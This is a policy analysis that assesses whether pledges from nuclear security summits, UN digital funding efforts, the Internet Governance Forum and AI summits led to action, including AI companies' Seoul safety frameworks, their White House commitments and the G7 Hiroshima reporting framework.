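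Some governments paid for others to keep their pledges. At the 2010 summit, Ukraine promised to give up all its highly enriched uranium, which can be used in bombs, by the next summit. The United States helped pay for the removal and for a new research facility in Kharkiv. The last shipment left in March 2012, days before the leaders met in Seoul. Canada helped to fund similar removals from Mexico and Vietnam.

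In 2012 two American non-profits, the Arms Control Association and the Partnership for Global Security, judged that governments had completed about 80% of the national pledges from the first summit. In 2016 the White House counted more than 260 national pledges from the first three summits and reported that governments had carried out nearly three-quarters of them.

These figures measure only compliance, and governments supplied much of the information. The United States had also been removing uranium from other countries since before the first summit, so governments would have kept some of these pledges without the summits. Ukraine's case is stronger evidence of follow-through because American officials had wanted its uranium for years, and Ukraine gave it up by a deadline based on the summit calendar.

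Russia did not attend the 2016 Nuclear Security Summit, and the leaders there did not plan another. They left the work to five existing bodies, including the International Atomic Energy Agency and Interpol, and a group of governments agreed to keep their officials in contact.

Progress then slowed. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, another American non-profit, counts the countries that hold at least a kilogram of material suitable for nuclear weapons. The number fell from 32 in 2012 to 24 in 2016 and 22 in 2018, and was still 22 in 2023. Some slowdown was inevitable, because the remaining holders include nuclear-armed states that have no intention of giving up their stocks. But in its 2023 index, the organisation also found security conditions getting worse in dozens of countries, for the first time since the index began in 2012. The end of the summits may have contributed, since leaders no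 longer had a deadline for producing results. Worse relations between Russia and the West could also explain much of it.

### The UN's money for digital cooperation

The Digital Cooperation Fund, which the UN launched in 2023, now supports the Global Digital Compact. It had received $8.58 million by the end of 2025, according to the UNDP Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Financial Reporting on Sources and Uses of Funds* (2026). Nine governments gave $4.65 million of this, and three private donors gave the rest. In 2025, the first full year after the UN's members adopted the Compact, the fund received only $1.42 million. Switzerland was the only government that contributed that year, alongside the Gates Foundation and the Omidyar Network.

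By then the fund had transferred $5.68 million, all of it to four UN bodies. The money has mostly paid for coordination, such as liaison between UN offices in Geneva and New York, an online portal and a conference on open-source software. The work closest to implementation is a set of safeguards for digital identity, payment and similar public systems. Nine countries are applying them and another 16 have asked for help.

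The Digital Cooperation Fund is seeking $7.5 million for the next stage of three projects, including the safeguards. That is more than five times the contributions it received in 2025. Even if it raises the full amount, it will remain a fund for coordination and advice. Divided equally among the UN's 193 members, all the money it had received by the end of 2025 would be about $44,000 each, too little to connect many schools to the internet.

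Governments at the 2025 WSIS review gave the larger financing question to another task force. Its members come from 24 organisations, including the World Bank and the OECD, according to ITU's *UNGIS Task Force on Strengthening Financial Mechanisms for Digital Development*. Governments asked it to assess the gaps, make concrete recommendations and report to CSTD in 2027. They also invited it to monitor financial commitments, but told the agencies to do all this "within existing resources".

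Specialists discussed the task force's work on 22 June 2026, before the task force had met, according to the WSIS Forum's *Sustainable financing for digital development* (2026). Most wanted it to build on existing mechanisms instead of creating new institutions. Rich countries took much the same position in 2003. That preference is sensible after the Digital Solidarity Fund, but the existing mechanisms have serious gaps. Speakers said that private investment rarely reached the poorest areas, and that payments on Kenya's foreign debt were 45 times its ICT sector's budget.

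Monitoring commitments could be the most useful part of the task force's mandate. GISWatch points out that Partner2Connect, a UN-backed platform on which companies and governments pledge money for internet access, has no way to ensure that they pay. APC wants the task force to support public tracking of commitments and outcomes. A public table of what each donor has pledged, signed and paid would be cheap to produce, but the task force has no power to make donors supply the figures.

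### Proposals for an AI capacity fund

In the Global Digital Compact, governments asked the UN Secretary-General for voluntary ways to finance AI skills, data and computing in developing countries. He responded with *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), which aims for every country to reach a "minimum irreducible AI capacity", according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*. The UN's tracking page, *Objective 5.9*, marks the milestone as "Completed" because the Secretary-General submitted the report, and the milestone did not require any country to receive money.

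*From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund to ensure AI benefits* (UN News, 2026) reported that Secretary-General António Guterres called for a Global Fund on AI with a target of $3 billion at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. In the speech, published by the United Nations, he described this as less than 1% of one technology company's yearly revenue. That shows the industry could afford it, but the same was true of the companies that sold computers to governments in 2005.

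One proposed source of money closely resembles the Geneva Principle. IT for Change's *Financing Digital Innovation Ecosystems in the Majority World* (2026), a report on a meeting at UN headquarters, describes a proposal for large technology platforms to voluntarily contribute a tiny share of the value of their transactions, for example 0.01% to 0.05%. Raising $3 billion would take $6 trillion of transactions at the higher rate, or $30 trillion at the lower rate. Customers may not notice such a small contribution, but each platform could still decline to contribute and rely on the others.

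At the same meeting, a UNDP official said the Digital Solidarity Fund had not succeeded, and another speaker saw very little willingness among donor countries to spend much more. Quintin Chou-Lambert of the UN's digital technology office was more hopeful. He argued that governments now understand more clearly than they did twenty years ago how much money and power depend on data. Higher stakes may well lead governments to spend more on AI, but they could spend it on their own industries.

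Guterres also said he would soon present recommendations for the fund, and that more than 20 countries had nominated centres for a network to share AI expertise, according to Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund to bridge technology*. Nominating a centre costs a government very little, so signed contributions from several large donors would be better evidence of support, preferably with an agreed rule for dividing the costs in later years, as the Multilateral Fund has.

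### How to recognise an unfunded pledge

Suppose a small country pledges that within three years it will be able to test the AI systems its hospitals and welfare offices use. The figures in this budget are invented.

| Item | Total cost over three years | Spending planned anyway | Extra cost | Money committed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six testers at $50,000 a year | $900,000 | $300,000 | $600,000 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
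| Computing | $450,000 | $0 | $450,000 | $0 | $450,000 |
| Training | $120,000 | $0 | $120,000 | $120,000 | $0 |
| Office and legal work | $80,000 | $50,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 | $0 |
| **Total** | **$1,550,000** | **$350,000** | **$1,200,000** | **$350,000** | **$850,000** |

The ministry already employs two of the six testers, so the pledge adds $1.2 million to its costs. Parliament has approved $230,000, and a donor has signed an agreement to pay for the training. These two sources cover 29% of the extra cost.

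The ministry could afford only one or two of the four new testers, and they would have no computers to run the tests on. The gaps are in salaries and computing, which the country has to pay for every year. From outside, the pledge could still appear to be on track, because the office would open on time, the donor would hold a training course, and the minister could report both to the next forum.

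A donor might then announce $850,000 for "AI capacity in developing countries". This doesn't close the gap, because the donor hasn't named the country or set a payment date. Even if the donor promised the whole sum to this ministry, the ministry would be safer planning for less. At the Global Fund's historical rate of payment, the expected amount would be about $778,000, and a new AI fund might do worse than an established health fund.

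An evaluator checking a capacity pledge should ask who will pay for each item, how much and by when, and look for an approved budget or a signed agreement. A government that can't answer these questions for the largest items has made an unfunded pledge, even if it wants to act. G20 promises that mention money have lower compliance scores, so a government may prefer to leave the amounts out, but then nobody else can see how much funding is missing.

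If 100 countries made this pledge at the same extra cost each, they would need $120 million in total. That is 14 times what the Digital Cooperation Fund had received by the end of 2025, but 4% of the $3 billion that Guterres wants to raise.

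## What a forum without decisions can achieve

The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) has met every year since 2006 without asking governments or companies to promise anything, which makes it the closest precedent for the UN AI Dialogue. An evaluator has to judge it by what people did after talking there, because there are no pledges whose funding could be checked.

### How the IGF works

In 2005 governments gave the IGF a mandate to discuss public policy on the internet, help organisations exchange information, advise on spreading affordable access and help find solutions to misuse.

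Soon after each annual meeting, the secretariat asks for feedback and for topics for the next one. A Multistakeholder Advisory Group of 40 people from governments, companies, civil society and the technical community, appointed by the UN Secretary-General, then advises on the themes and picks workshops from public proposals. Since 2022, a separate Leadership Panel of 15 people has tried to make the forum more visible to senior politicians and executives.

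The 2025 meeting in Lillestrøm, Norway, had 262 sessions and about 9,400 participants, roughly 3,400 of them in person, according to the IGF Secretariat's *IGF 2025 Progress Report* (2026). Session organisers sent in their main points within hours, and the secretariat condensed these into "IGF Messages". Between meetings, best practice forums collect experience on a problem, policy networks look for gaps in policy, and 32 independent groups known as dynamic coalitions work on subjects they choose.

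The secretariat belongs to the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA) but depends mainly on donations, and a different country hosts the meeting each year. In 2025 the community wanted more policy networks and best practice forums than the four the IGF could afford.

### The main study and its witnesses

Caeiro, Zsiboracs and colleagues (2024) wrote *Net Effects* for the British government. To look for the IGF's effects, they interviewed 48 people and used software to analyse more than 1,500 IGF documents.

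All 48 respondents had long experience of the forum. On a scale of 1 to 5, 93% rated their support for renewing its mandate at 4 or higher, but only 70% rated its policy impact on their own region or group that highly. People who keep going to a meeting usually think it is worthwhile, so the lower figure is more informative.

The documents show what people discussed, not what they did afterwards. Disinformation became one of the ten most discussed themes in 2017, after the scandals over the 2016 elections, and generative AI became a popular topic in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. The IGF evidently picks up new subjects quickly, but in both cases it was responding to events.

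### Four routes from discussion to action

Discussion could affect policy in at least four ways, and the table shows how strong the evidence is for each. Evidence is strong if records show that a decision-maker used something from the IGF and probably would not have acted without it. It is moderate if records show that use but the decision-maker might have acted anyway, and weak if it depends on timing or on participants' own accounts.

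| Route | How it would work | Main case | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared problem definitions | Opponents come to describe a problem in the same way, so they can agree more easily later | The end of US oversight of internet names and addresses | Weak, with one good witness |
| Contacts | People meet at the forum and later work together | Brazil's bill on disinformation | Weak, but easy to check |
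| National and regional offshoots | Local forums apply ideas to local laws and networks | Internet exchange points | Weak |
| Ideas carried into bodies that decide | A regulator or parliament uses a document from the forum | Community networks in Brazil | Moderate |

A forum that makes no decisions can help its participants agree on what the problem is. Until 2016 the US government oversaw the management of the internet's central lists of names and addresses. Other governments had objected for years, and in 2012 a UN treaty conference on telecommunications broke down partly over who should govern the internet. In March 2014 the United States announced that it would give up its role if the internet community produced an acceptable plan. People argued about the plan at Internet Governance Forum (IGF) meetings for two years, and the handover took place in September 2016.

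A North American government official told Caeiro and colleagues that informal conversations at the IGF had influenced policy recommendations. The official worked on the policy, so this account is more credible than a bystander's. However, working groups outside the IGF wrote the plan, and the United States had conceded the most divisive point before those groups started.

Best practice forums also try to define problems. One worked on online violence against women from 2016 to 2021. An African campaigner thought the forum had made platforms take the problem more seriously, but had also encouraged some governments to pass well-meant laws that could do harm. Caeiro and colleagues don't identify a company policy that changed as a result.

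**Contacts.** Several Brazilian legislators went to the 2019 meeting in Berlin, where they heard about the European Union's plans to regulate online platforms. One of them wrote a bill against disinformation the following year. A campaigner who had talked to them in Berlin says they then invited the campaigner's group to the first drafting meetings. Invitations and early drafts could confirm this account. But legislators who travel to Berlin to discuss disinformation probably want to regulate it already. The bill passed the Senate in 2020 and then stalled in the lower house.

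A company representative credited the Berlin meeting with shaping the Christchurch Call, in which governments and platforms promised to act against terrorist content online. Governments launched the Call in May 2019, six months before the meeting, so the meeting could only have affected the Call's later development.

Supporters of the IGF most often cite internet exchange points, where local networks pass traffic directly to each other, as an achievement. Without one, an email between two offices in Nairobi may travel through Europe, and both networks pay for the detour. Africa had about 12 working exchange points in 2007, 19 in 2010, 46 in 2020 and 53 in 2023. Caeiro and colleagues describe the IGF as a key driver of this growth. Experts explained exchange points at its global meetings, its regional offshoots looked for funding from 2012, and its national offshoots brought rival operators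 and regulators together.

Growth in Africa's internet exchange points barely changed after the regional forums took up funding. The continent gained about 2.3 a year from 2007 to 2010, 2.7 a year in the next decade and 2.3 a year after that. These rates come from four counts, which are too few to rule out an effect, and the first count is one interviewee's estimate.

Other organisations were working on the same problem. In 2010 the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes internet access and standards, set a goal of making 80% of African internet traffic locally accessible by 2020 (Kende, *Lessons from Kenya and Nigeria's Internet Exchange Point Growth*, 2020). In August 2010 it held the first meeting of a specialist forum for African network operators (Internet Society, *African Peering and Interconnection Forum*, 2011). The EU and Luxembourg helped pay for exchange points.

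In Kenya and Nigeria, the share of internet traffic exchanged locally rose from 30% to 70% between 2012 and 2020. The Internet Society credited this to local engineers, regulators and businesses. Five years later, as governments prepared to decide the future of the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), Internet Society (2025) listed internet exchange points, which keep traffic local, among the IGF's achievements. Both accounts could be true, since some of the same people attended the IGF, but neither shows how many exchange points would exist without it.

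The summary of a 2018 IGF session makes a narrower claim, that discussions at Bosnia's national forum led to an internet exchange point there. This is weak evidence, because it is a single remark in the summary of a session about youth participation. The claim could be tested by asking the exchange point's founders whether they met at the forum and what they had planned before it.

The number of national and regional forums has grown more than sixfold since 2011. According to one participant, Uganda's government presented its draft cyber laws at the national forum in 2009 and 2010 and took comments. Comparing the drafts would show whether the comments changed anything. Consultation doesn't guarantee a good law, since Uganda later used its 2011 Computer Misuse Act to prosecute critics of the president.

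**A forum's ideas can reach bodies that make decisions.** Community networks are small networks that residents own and run, usually in places where companies can't make a profit. An IGF dynamic coalition on the subject wrote a manual for them. When Brazil's telecommunications regulator, Anatel, recognised community networks in 2020, it cited the manual in its announcement. This is the best evidence for any of the four routes, because the body that made the decision named an IGF document.

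Anatel might have acted even without the manual. Two campaign groups, APC and Mexico's Rizomatica, led much of the coalition's work with money from Canadian and Swedish aid agencies, and they could have lobbied regulators directly. Argentina, Bolivia, Kenya and Mexico also introduced licences for community networks, and Caeiro and colleagues count all four as results of IGF discussions. But Mexico created its licence in a 2014 law, before the coalition existed.

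Some supporters credit the IGF with much more, on weaker evidence. InternetNZ's *Footprints of 20 Years of the Internet Governance Forum* reports that 93% of top-level domains, such as .com and .nz, use a security system called DNSSEC, and lists this among successes "sparked by IGF discussions". ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names, requires DNSSEC in its contracts for the hundreds of new top-level domains it has approved since 2012. That requirement alone explains much of the 93%.

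### What critics object to

The oldest criticism of the IGF is that it never makes decisions. Some developing countries and Russia dislike a system in which non-governmental bodies run the internet's central resources and governments can only discuss how they are run. They see a forum without decisions as protecting that system. Supporters of the system often like the IGF for the same reason.

Critics also complain that governments make little use of what the IGF produces. Nobody has to reply to the IGF Messages, and the secretariat has no procedure for following up on them with ministries. Caeiro and colleagues found that even within the IGF, it was unclear how much national forums influenced the global agenda.

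Some powerful states and companies do attend, so the complaint that they stay away is only partly right. The United States and China were among the countries with the most people on site in 2025, and Google, Meta and TikTok sent senior staff. But the mix of participants depends heavily on the host. Companies supplied 37% of participants in Japan in 2023 and 14% in Norway in 2025, while the government share rose from 16% in Japan to 48% in Saudi Arabia in 2024.

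It matters more whether attendees can act on what they hear, and whether they come back. Newcomers made up more than half of the participants each year from 2018 to 2023, although their share fell to 36% in 2025. They broaden the discussion, but rivals usually need more than one meeting to build trust.

Money is a persistent problem, because a forum that can't count on next year's income has difficulty following an issue for the several years that a new law or network usually takes. In January 2026 the United States announced its withdrawal from UN DESA, which Payne and McDonald expect to affect funding. The UN's regular budget also fell by about 7%, from $3.72 billion in 2025 to $3.45 billion in 2026, according to CircleID's *The First Casualty*.

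### Reforms since 2012

In 2012 a CSTD working group recommended improvements to the IGF in five areas. The IGF Secretariat still described their implementation as "ongoing" in its report for 2025. In April 2026 UN DESA brought experts together to discuss what should change next. Many of the suggestions listed in its *Internet Governance Forum Expert Group Meeting* (2026) concern the same five areas.

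| Area | What the IGF has tried | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Results and visibility | Best practice forums, policy networks, IGF Messages and the Leadership Panel | Many more documents, but the experts still wanted clearer ones and a way to measure impact |
| Working methods | Earlier calls for nominations, and a programme built around fewer issues | A more focused programme, though the experts found the roles of the IGF's various bodies unclear |
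| Funding | Appeals to a wider range of donors | Most costs still depend on voluntary money |
| Participation | Online access, remote hubs, and tracks for young people and legislators | Nearly 60 more countries took part in 2023 than in 2016, but over 70% of participants in 2025 came from highly developed countries |
| Links with other bodies | Sessions with UN agencies and parliaments | 26 UN bodies took part in 2025, with little sign of whether they used the results |

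The reforms have plainly worked better on attendance and publications, which the secretariat controls, than on money or use by governments.

The parliamentary track is the most promising, because legislators can turn an idea into a bill. The IGF first tried it in 2011 and has held it regularly since 2019. In 2025, about 120 legislators and parliamentary staff attended it in Norway, and legislators at the West African forum adopted a declaration with proposals for new laws. In a few years, researchers could check which proposals reached a parliament and whether their sponsors were already planning them before the forum.

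### Does binding nobody make people more candid?

Defenders of the IGF argue that its lack of power is an advantage. One participant told Caeiro and colleagues that "people can speak freely because we're not trying to negotiate a document". If officials don't have to defend a text, they can admit doubts, and companies and campaigners can join in as equals.

Good evidence supports the claim about participation. CircleID's *WSIS+20* recounts that governments kept everyone else out of the room when they negotiated the twenty-year review of WSIS in December 2025. Even an advisory board backed by the negotiations' leaders could not sit in as a silent observer. Governments had put most of the 127 paragraphs in brackets by 11 December, and they were still challenging 55 of them a day later. At the IGF, by contrast, campaigners and engineers can question a minister directly.

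The evidence for candour is weaker because it comes almost entirely from people who like the IGF. The secretariat also streamed and transcribed every session in 2025, which gives careful officials a reason to keep to prepared remarks. One interviewee's best example of a frank exchange was a fifteen-minute talk with a Mexican senator on the stairs. People can also talk this way at negotiating conferences, so the chance to meet informally may matter more than the absence of a negotiated text.

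Drafting a text does not always drive people away. In April 2024, governments, companies and campaigners at NETmundial+10, a conference in São Paulo, agreed on guidelines for making decisions together. But the guidelines were voluntary and mostly about procedure. The same groups might have found it much harder to agree on rules that cost money.

Candid discussion can also help those who want to avoid regulation. A company representative from Latin America called the IGF a good "containment box", where companies can discuss issues such as content moderation before regulators take them up. Regulators may learn from these discussions and write better rules. Companies may also use them to prepare their objections, and they can keep talking indefinitely because the forum makes no decisions.

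Researchers could test the defence with existing records, such as the nearly 1,000 workshop transcripts that Caeiro and colleagues analysed. They could find officials who spoke on the same subject at the IGF and in a UN negotiation in the same year, then compare what they said. The defence would gain support if officials more often admitted failures at home, asked real questions or departed from their government's written position at the IGF than in the negotiation. It would be much weaker if they repeated the same statements in both places.

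Frank talk also has to affect what participants do afterwards. Interviews a year later could show whether an official changed a draft or contacted someone from the session. The best test of the effect on participation would be a forum that started negotiating texts after years of open discussion. If companies left or began sending lawyers instead of engineers, that would support the defenders of forums without decisions.

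### Permanent status

Governments extended the IGF's mandate by five years in 2010 and by ten in 2015, and the UN General Assembly made it permanent in December 2025. The first annual meeting since then takes place in Nairobi on 14–18 December 2026.

Nobody challenged the proposal to make the IGF permanent, according to CircleID. Governments argued over whether to add a separate track in which they could negotiate recommendations. Supporters of the IGF feared the track would turn it into another intergovernmental body. Governments compromised by asking the forum to work on a "dialogue among Governments with the participation of all stakeholders". The experts who met in April 2026 suggested adapting existing ministerial sessions for this dialogue.

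The resolution is much less definite about money. The Assembly promised the secretariat "appropriate staffing and resources", but "in accordance with United Nations budgetary procedures", so the amount depends on later budget decisions. It also invited the Secretary-General to propose sustainable funding before its session ended in September 2026. At the April meeting, UN DESA's experts expected the regular budget to cover only part of the costs and voluntary contributions to pay for most of the staff, premises and activities. They also suggested using UN regional headquarters in years when no country offers to host.

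The IGF must report to CSTD each year on how it is improving its working methods and participation. The resolution also calls on UN agencies to take the forum's results into account, but doesn't require them to explain what they did with them. The General Assembly will next review WSIS as a whole in 2035.

The IGF's survival for twenty years shows that enough governments and donors wanted it to continue. They may have found it useful, but governments also had little reason to close a forum that imposed no duties and cost most of them little. Some governments may have preferred it because the alternative was a body with more power over the internet. Governments would probably have voted to continue the IGF whether it had changed many national policies or almost none.

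The 2025 decision to make the IGF permanent also removed an incentive to collect evidence of its achievements. The secretariat, the Internet Society and ICANN had all published accounts of those achievements because the forum's future was in doubt. The accounts were partly advocacy, but they named cases that outsiders could check.

In April, the experts asked for new metrics, including measures of the IGF's ability to bring people together, its contribution to policy dialogue and its level of participation. The forum will probably score well on these, since they mostly measure activity. The secretariat could learn more by choosing ten specific ideas from the Nairobi meeting and asking regulators, ministries and companies each year until 2029 whether they had used them. It would also need to publish the ideas that nobody had used.

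## Whether AI summit pledges were kept

The AI summits, unlike the Internet Governance Forum, have produced pledges that an evaluator can check one at a time. Companies and governments made different pledges, and the companies' record is easier to judge because one of their main promises was to publish a document by a set date.

### The Seoul deadline

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, developers of advanced AI signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The list of signatories grew to twenty companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and three Chinese developers (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI). *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) summarises the commitments. Each company promised to assess its models for severe risks, set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable, and explain what it would do if a model reached one. It also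 promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't bring the risk back below the threshold. Each company was to publish a safety framework covering these points by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

Honouring the commitment required little more than staff time. By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, twelve of the twenty signatories (60%) had published a framework. Zhang and colleagues count the other eight, including all three Chinese companies, as having failed to honour the commitment.

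The publication dates help distinguish companies that acted because of the pledge from those that would have published anyway. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind published its own a few days before the Seoul summit. The promise to publish therefore required almost nothing new from these three. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first frameworks in the week before the Paris summit or on its opening day. They might have published something in 2025 anyway, because the EU was drafting rules for the same kind of model, but they probably would not have all published in the same week without the deadline.

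A count from late 2026 would be weaker evidence of the Seoul pledge's effect, because the law now requires many of these companies to publish a framework. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers of advanced AI to publish a framework and follow it. A similar New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the EU's code of practice also asks for a framework. A signatory that first published in 2026 may have done so only to comply with one of these rules. Zhang and colleagues say the voluntary frameworks informed all three sets of rules. If so, the Seoul commitments may have had some influence even on companies that ignored them.

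Chinese companies may still be working on safety despite the missing frameworks. Seventeen signed domestic commitments in December 2024 that include testing models before release, and five more signed an updated version in July 2025. Chinese law also requires providers of many public AI services to pass a security assessment, though the assessment mostly covers content rather than catastrophic risks. But a survey by Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety in China, found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published the results of their risk evaluations.

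### Publishing a framework and following it

A company can publish a framework and then not follow it, or rewrite it when it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic took a costly step under its framework, but it also withdrew a promise.

Anthropic followed its framework's call for caution in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against theft and misuse because it couldn't clearly rule out that the model had reached a danger threshold. In February 2026, however, it dropped its promise to pause developing models if its safety measures were inadequate. It cited collective action problems, meaning roughly that a company that stops alone loses ground to rivals. The policy director of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and had helped Anthropic write the original policy, worried that risk could now rise gradually without anything forcing a company to stop.

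The withdrawn promise was clear and demanding, and there was no penalty for breaking it, so it is a good test of the enforcement view. The result supports that view, though it is only one case. Anthropic changed its policy openly and lost some goodwill by doing so, which suggests that it took the written promise seriously enough to remove it rather than ignore it.

The change is hard to reconcile with the Seoul text, in which every signatory promised to stop if it couldn't control a severe risk. But the companies set their own thresholds, so any of them can argue that its models haven't reached one. An evaluator who compares a company's conduct only with its current framework will miss promises that the company has removed. It would be better to keep a copy of each version of the framework and judge the company against the version in force when it made the pledge.

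Outsiders can see whether a framework exists, but they usually can't see whether staff follow it. Zhang and colleagues cite Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, who argued that pausing development is so expensive that companies have strong incentives to comply superficially. He recommended internal audits, and other researchers have proposed third-party reviews.

California's law adds a small penalty, a fine of at most $1 million. New York's maximum is $3 million for repeat violations. A company with $20 billion in yearly revenue earns $1 million in about 26 minutes. If following the framework would delay a major model by a month, the fine alone would not persuade the company to wait. A court case could hurt the company more than the fine would, by revealing what it knew.

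### The 2023 White House commitments

The most detailed audit of AI companies' promises covers an earlier set, eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Seven companies made them in July 2023, and another eight joined in September. Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). The commitments included testing models before release, protecting them from theft, helping people recognise AI-generated content and reporting what models can and can't do.

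In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, which they based on the wording of the eight commitments. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own public documents, available by 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described, and 0 if they didn't. The researchers excluded leaks, news reports and outside analysis.

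The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), and Apple scored lowest, with four (13%). Companies did worst on protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. They averaged 17% on this commitment, and eleven scored zero, so the other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) must have averaged a little over half.

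Early signatories scored higher. The six highest scorers all signed in July 2023, and each scored at least 60%. Inflection was the only July signatory outside the top six. Since OpenAI scored 83%, the top six averaged at least 64%, and the other ten companies averaged at most about 47%.

Signing early probably didn't cause this gap. The White House went first to the companies with the most advanced models, and the six top scorers also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that works on AI safety. Later signatories such as Salesforce and Palantir had different businesses, and Wang and colleagues note that the commitment on model weights makes little sense for companies that mostly don't develop models. The first group also had 17 months to act before the study's cut-off date, while Apple had five.

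The wording of the commitments also makes it harder to judge whether companies kept them. The July 2023 commitments applied only to models more powerful than any already released, including GPT-4. In September the White House changed this to models more powerful than each company's own best. Under the July wording, a company that never overtook GPT-4 could have kept its promise by doing nothing. The study instead assessed each company's general practices, which is more useful for judging safety but isn't strictly a test of compliance.

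A score based on public documents can also miss what companies do privately. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. A company that lets only twelve employees copy its model weights and watches for insider theft would score zero on model weights if it told nobody. Another company could score 100% by publishing controls that it rarely enforces. This matters most for security, because companies have good reasons not to explain their defences to thieves. Similarly, DeepSeek, a Chinese company outside the study, has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking skills but hasn't published the results.

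Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and argue that companies could reveal more without harming their security or business. The low score for model weights is therefore good evidence of secrecy but much weaker evidence of poor security. Companies also get credit for a practice whether or not the commitments prompted it, so the study doesn't measure the commitments' effect. The researchers suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a pledge, partly to show what they changed because of it.

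The White House created no procedure for checking the companies' commitments. By contrast, President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI gave federal agencies tasks with deadlines, and the agencies reported finishing on time all the tasks due within 270 days. The government later rescinded the order, but nobody cancelled the companies' commitments. The non-binding text therefore outlasted the binding one, though no official was responsible for checking whether companies still followed it.

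### The Hiroshima code and its reports

The G7 tried to fix the lack of reporting. In October 2023 its members adopted a voluntary code of conduct through the Hiroshima AI Process. The code lists eleven actions for organisations that develop advanced AI, such as testing models, reporting incidents and labelling AI-generated content. In February 2025 the OECD launched a reporting framework for organisations to explain how they apply the code.

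Its questions fall into seven areas:

- identifying and evaluating risks
- managing risks and information security
- being open about what advanced systems can do
- governing the organisation and handling incidents
- showing where digital content came from
- research on safety
- using AI for wider human benefit

Most of the questions call for a written answer rather than a number. Twenty organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, took part in the first round in 2025.

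The OECD publishes companies' answers but doesn't verify them. The reports resemble those that UNESCO asks governments for, except that companies have a more direct commercial interest in looking careful. An answer could still be useful if it is specific. If a company writes that an outside team tests every major model for four weeks before release, a journalist can ask the team whether this happened, whereas nobody can check a claim that the company "takes external testing seriously".

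It is also impossible to calculate a response rate, because there is no list of the organisations that ought to report. Twenty reports would be a good result if 25 organisations developed advanced AI, but a poor one if 200 did. Companies with something to show are the most likely to volunteer, so readers can't tell from the reports how the average developer behaves.

The G7 updated the framework in May 2026, around a meeting of its digital ministers. The leaders met in Évian, France, a month later, but their texts didn't mention it (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). AI executives had lunch with the leaders there, and the leaders could have asked those whose companies hadn't reported why not. A reporting system can continue without the leaders' attention, but companies then risk little by not reporting.

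### What governments did after the summits

Governments' summit declarations contain fewer testable promises than the companies' pledges, but several concrete developments followed the declarations. The table gives a rough judgement of whether each would have happened anyway.

| Summit | What governments agreed or announced | What followed | Would it have happened anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Safety institutes in Britain and the United States | Both opened and began testing models | Probably, perhaps later |
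| Bletchley, November 2023 | A shared scientific report on advanced AI | An interim report in May 2024 and full reports in January 2025 and February 2026 | Probably not in this form |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Cooperation between safety institutes | An international network, launched in November 2024 | Less formally |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Proposals on thresholds for severe risks before the next summit | No shared thresholds | Not applicable |
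| Paris, February 2025 | A statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which the United States and Britain didn't sign | Current AI, a foundation for public-interest projects, with an initial $400 million | Possibly, since donors could have given without a summit |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Voluntary initiatives to spread the benefits of AI | Too early to judge | Too early to judge |

Britain's AI safety institute began as a taskforce that the government announced, with £100 million, months before the Bletchley summit. Supporters of the summits often cite the safety institutes, but *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes both Britain's institute and the summit as responses to concern after the release of ChatGPT. If so, the summit doesn't deserve full credit for the institute. A House of Lords committee had earlier proposed holding a global AI summit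 in London by the end of 2019, but nothing came of the proposal until ChatGPT made the subject urgent.

Countries that opened institutes later are more likely to have been acting on summit pledges. Japan, South Korea and Canada all opened theirs in the year or so after Bletchley, and their officials had seen the British model at the summits. But concern about ChatGPT was just as strong in those countries, so the dates alone don't show that the summits led to the institutes. A researcher could look for evidence of the summits' influence in the countries' budget papers.

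The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has survived a change of president. It signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The Trump administration is unenthusiastic about the earlier summits' safety agenda, so it presumably keeps the institute because it finds the testing useful. In June 2026 an order from President Trump also created a voluntary scheme under which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. According to Tanner and colleagues, the order doesn't directly mention testing, and it is unclear whether the scheme will connect to the institute's work.

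The international network of institutes is more clearly a product of the summits, because governments agreed in Seoul to cooperate on safety science and launched the network six months later. Without the summits, national institutes would probably still have exchanged results, as Britain and the United States had already agreed to do in April 2024, but countries such as Kenya might have been left out. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name and become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes the technical work well and may make membership easier for governments that dislike the word "safety".

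The International AI Safety Report is the strongest case. Governments at Bletchley asked for a specific report and named the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead it. Britain provided the secretariat, and each later summit served as a deadline. Thirty countries nominated experts to advise on the first full report. Researchers would have reviewed the evidence without a summit, but probably not with advisers chosen by so many governments. The report's publication alone doesn't show whether it changed any government's policy.

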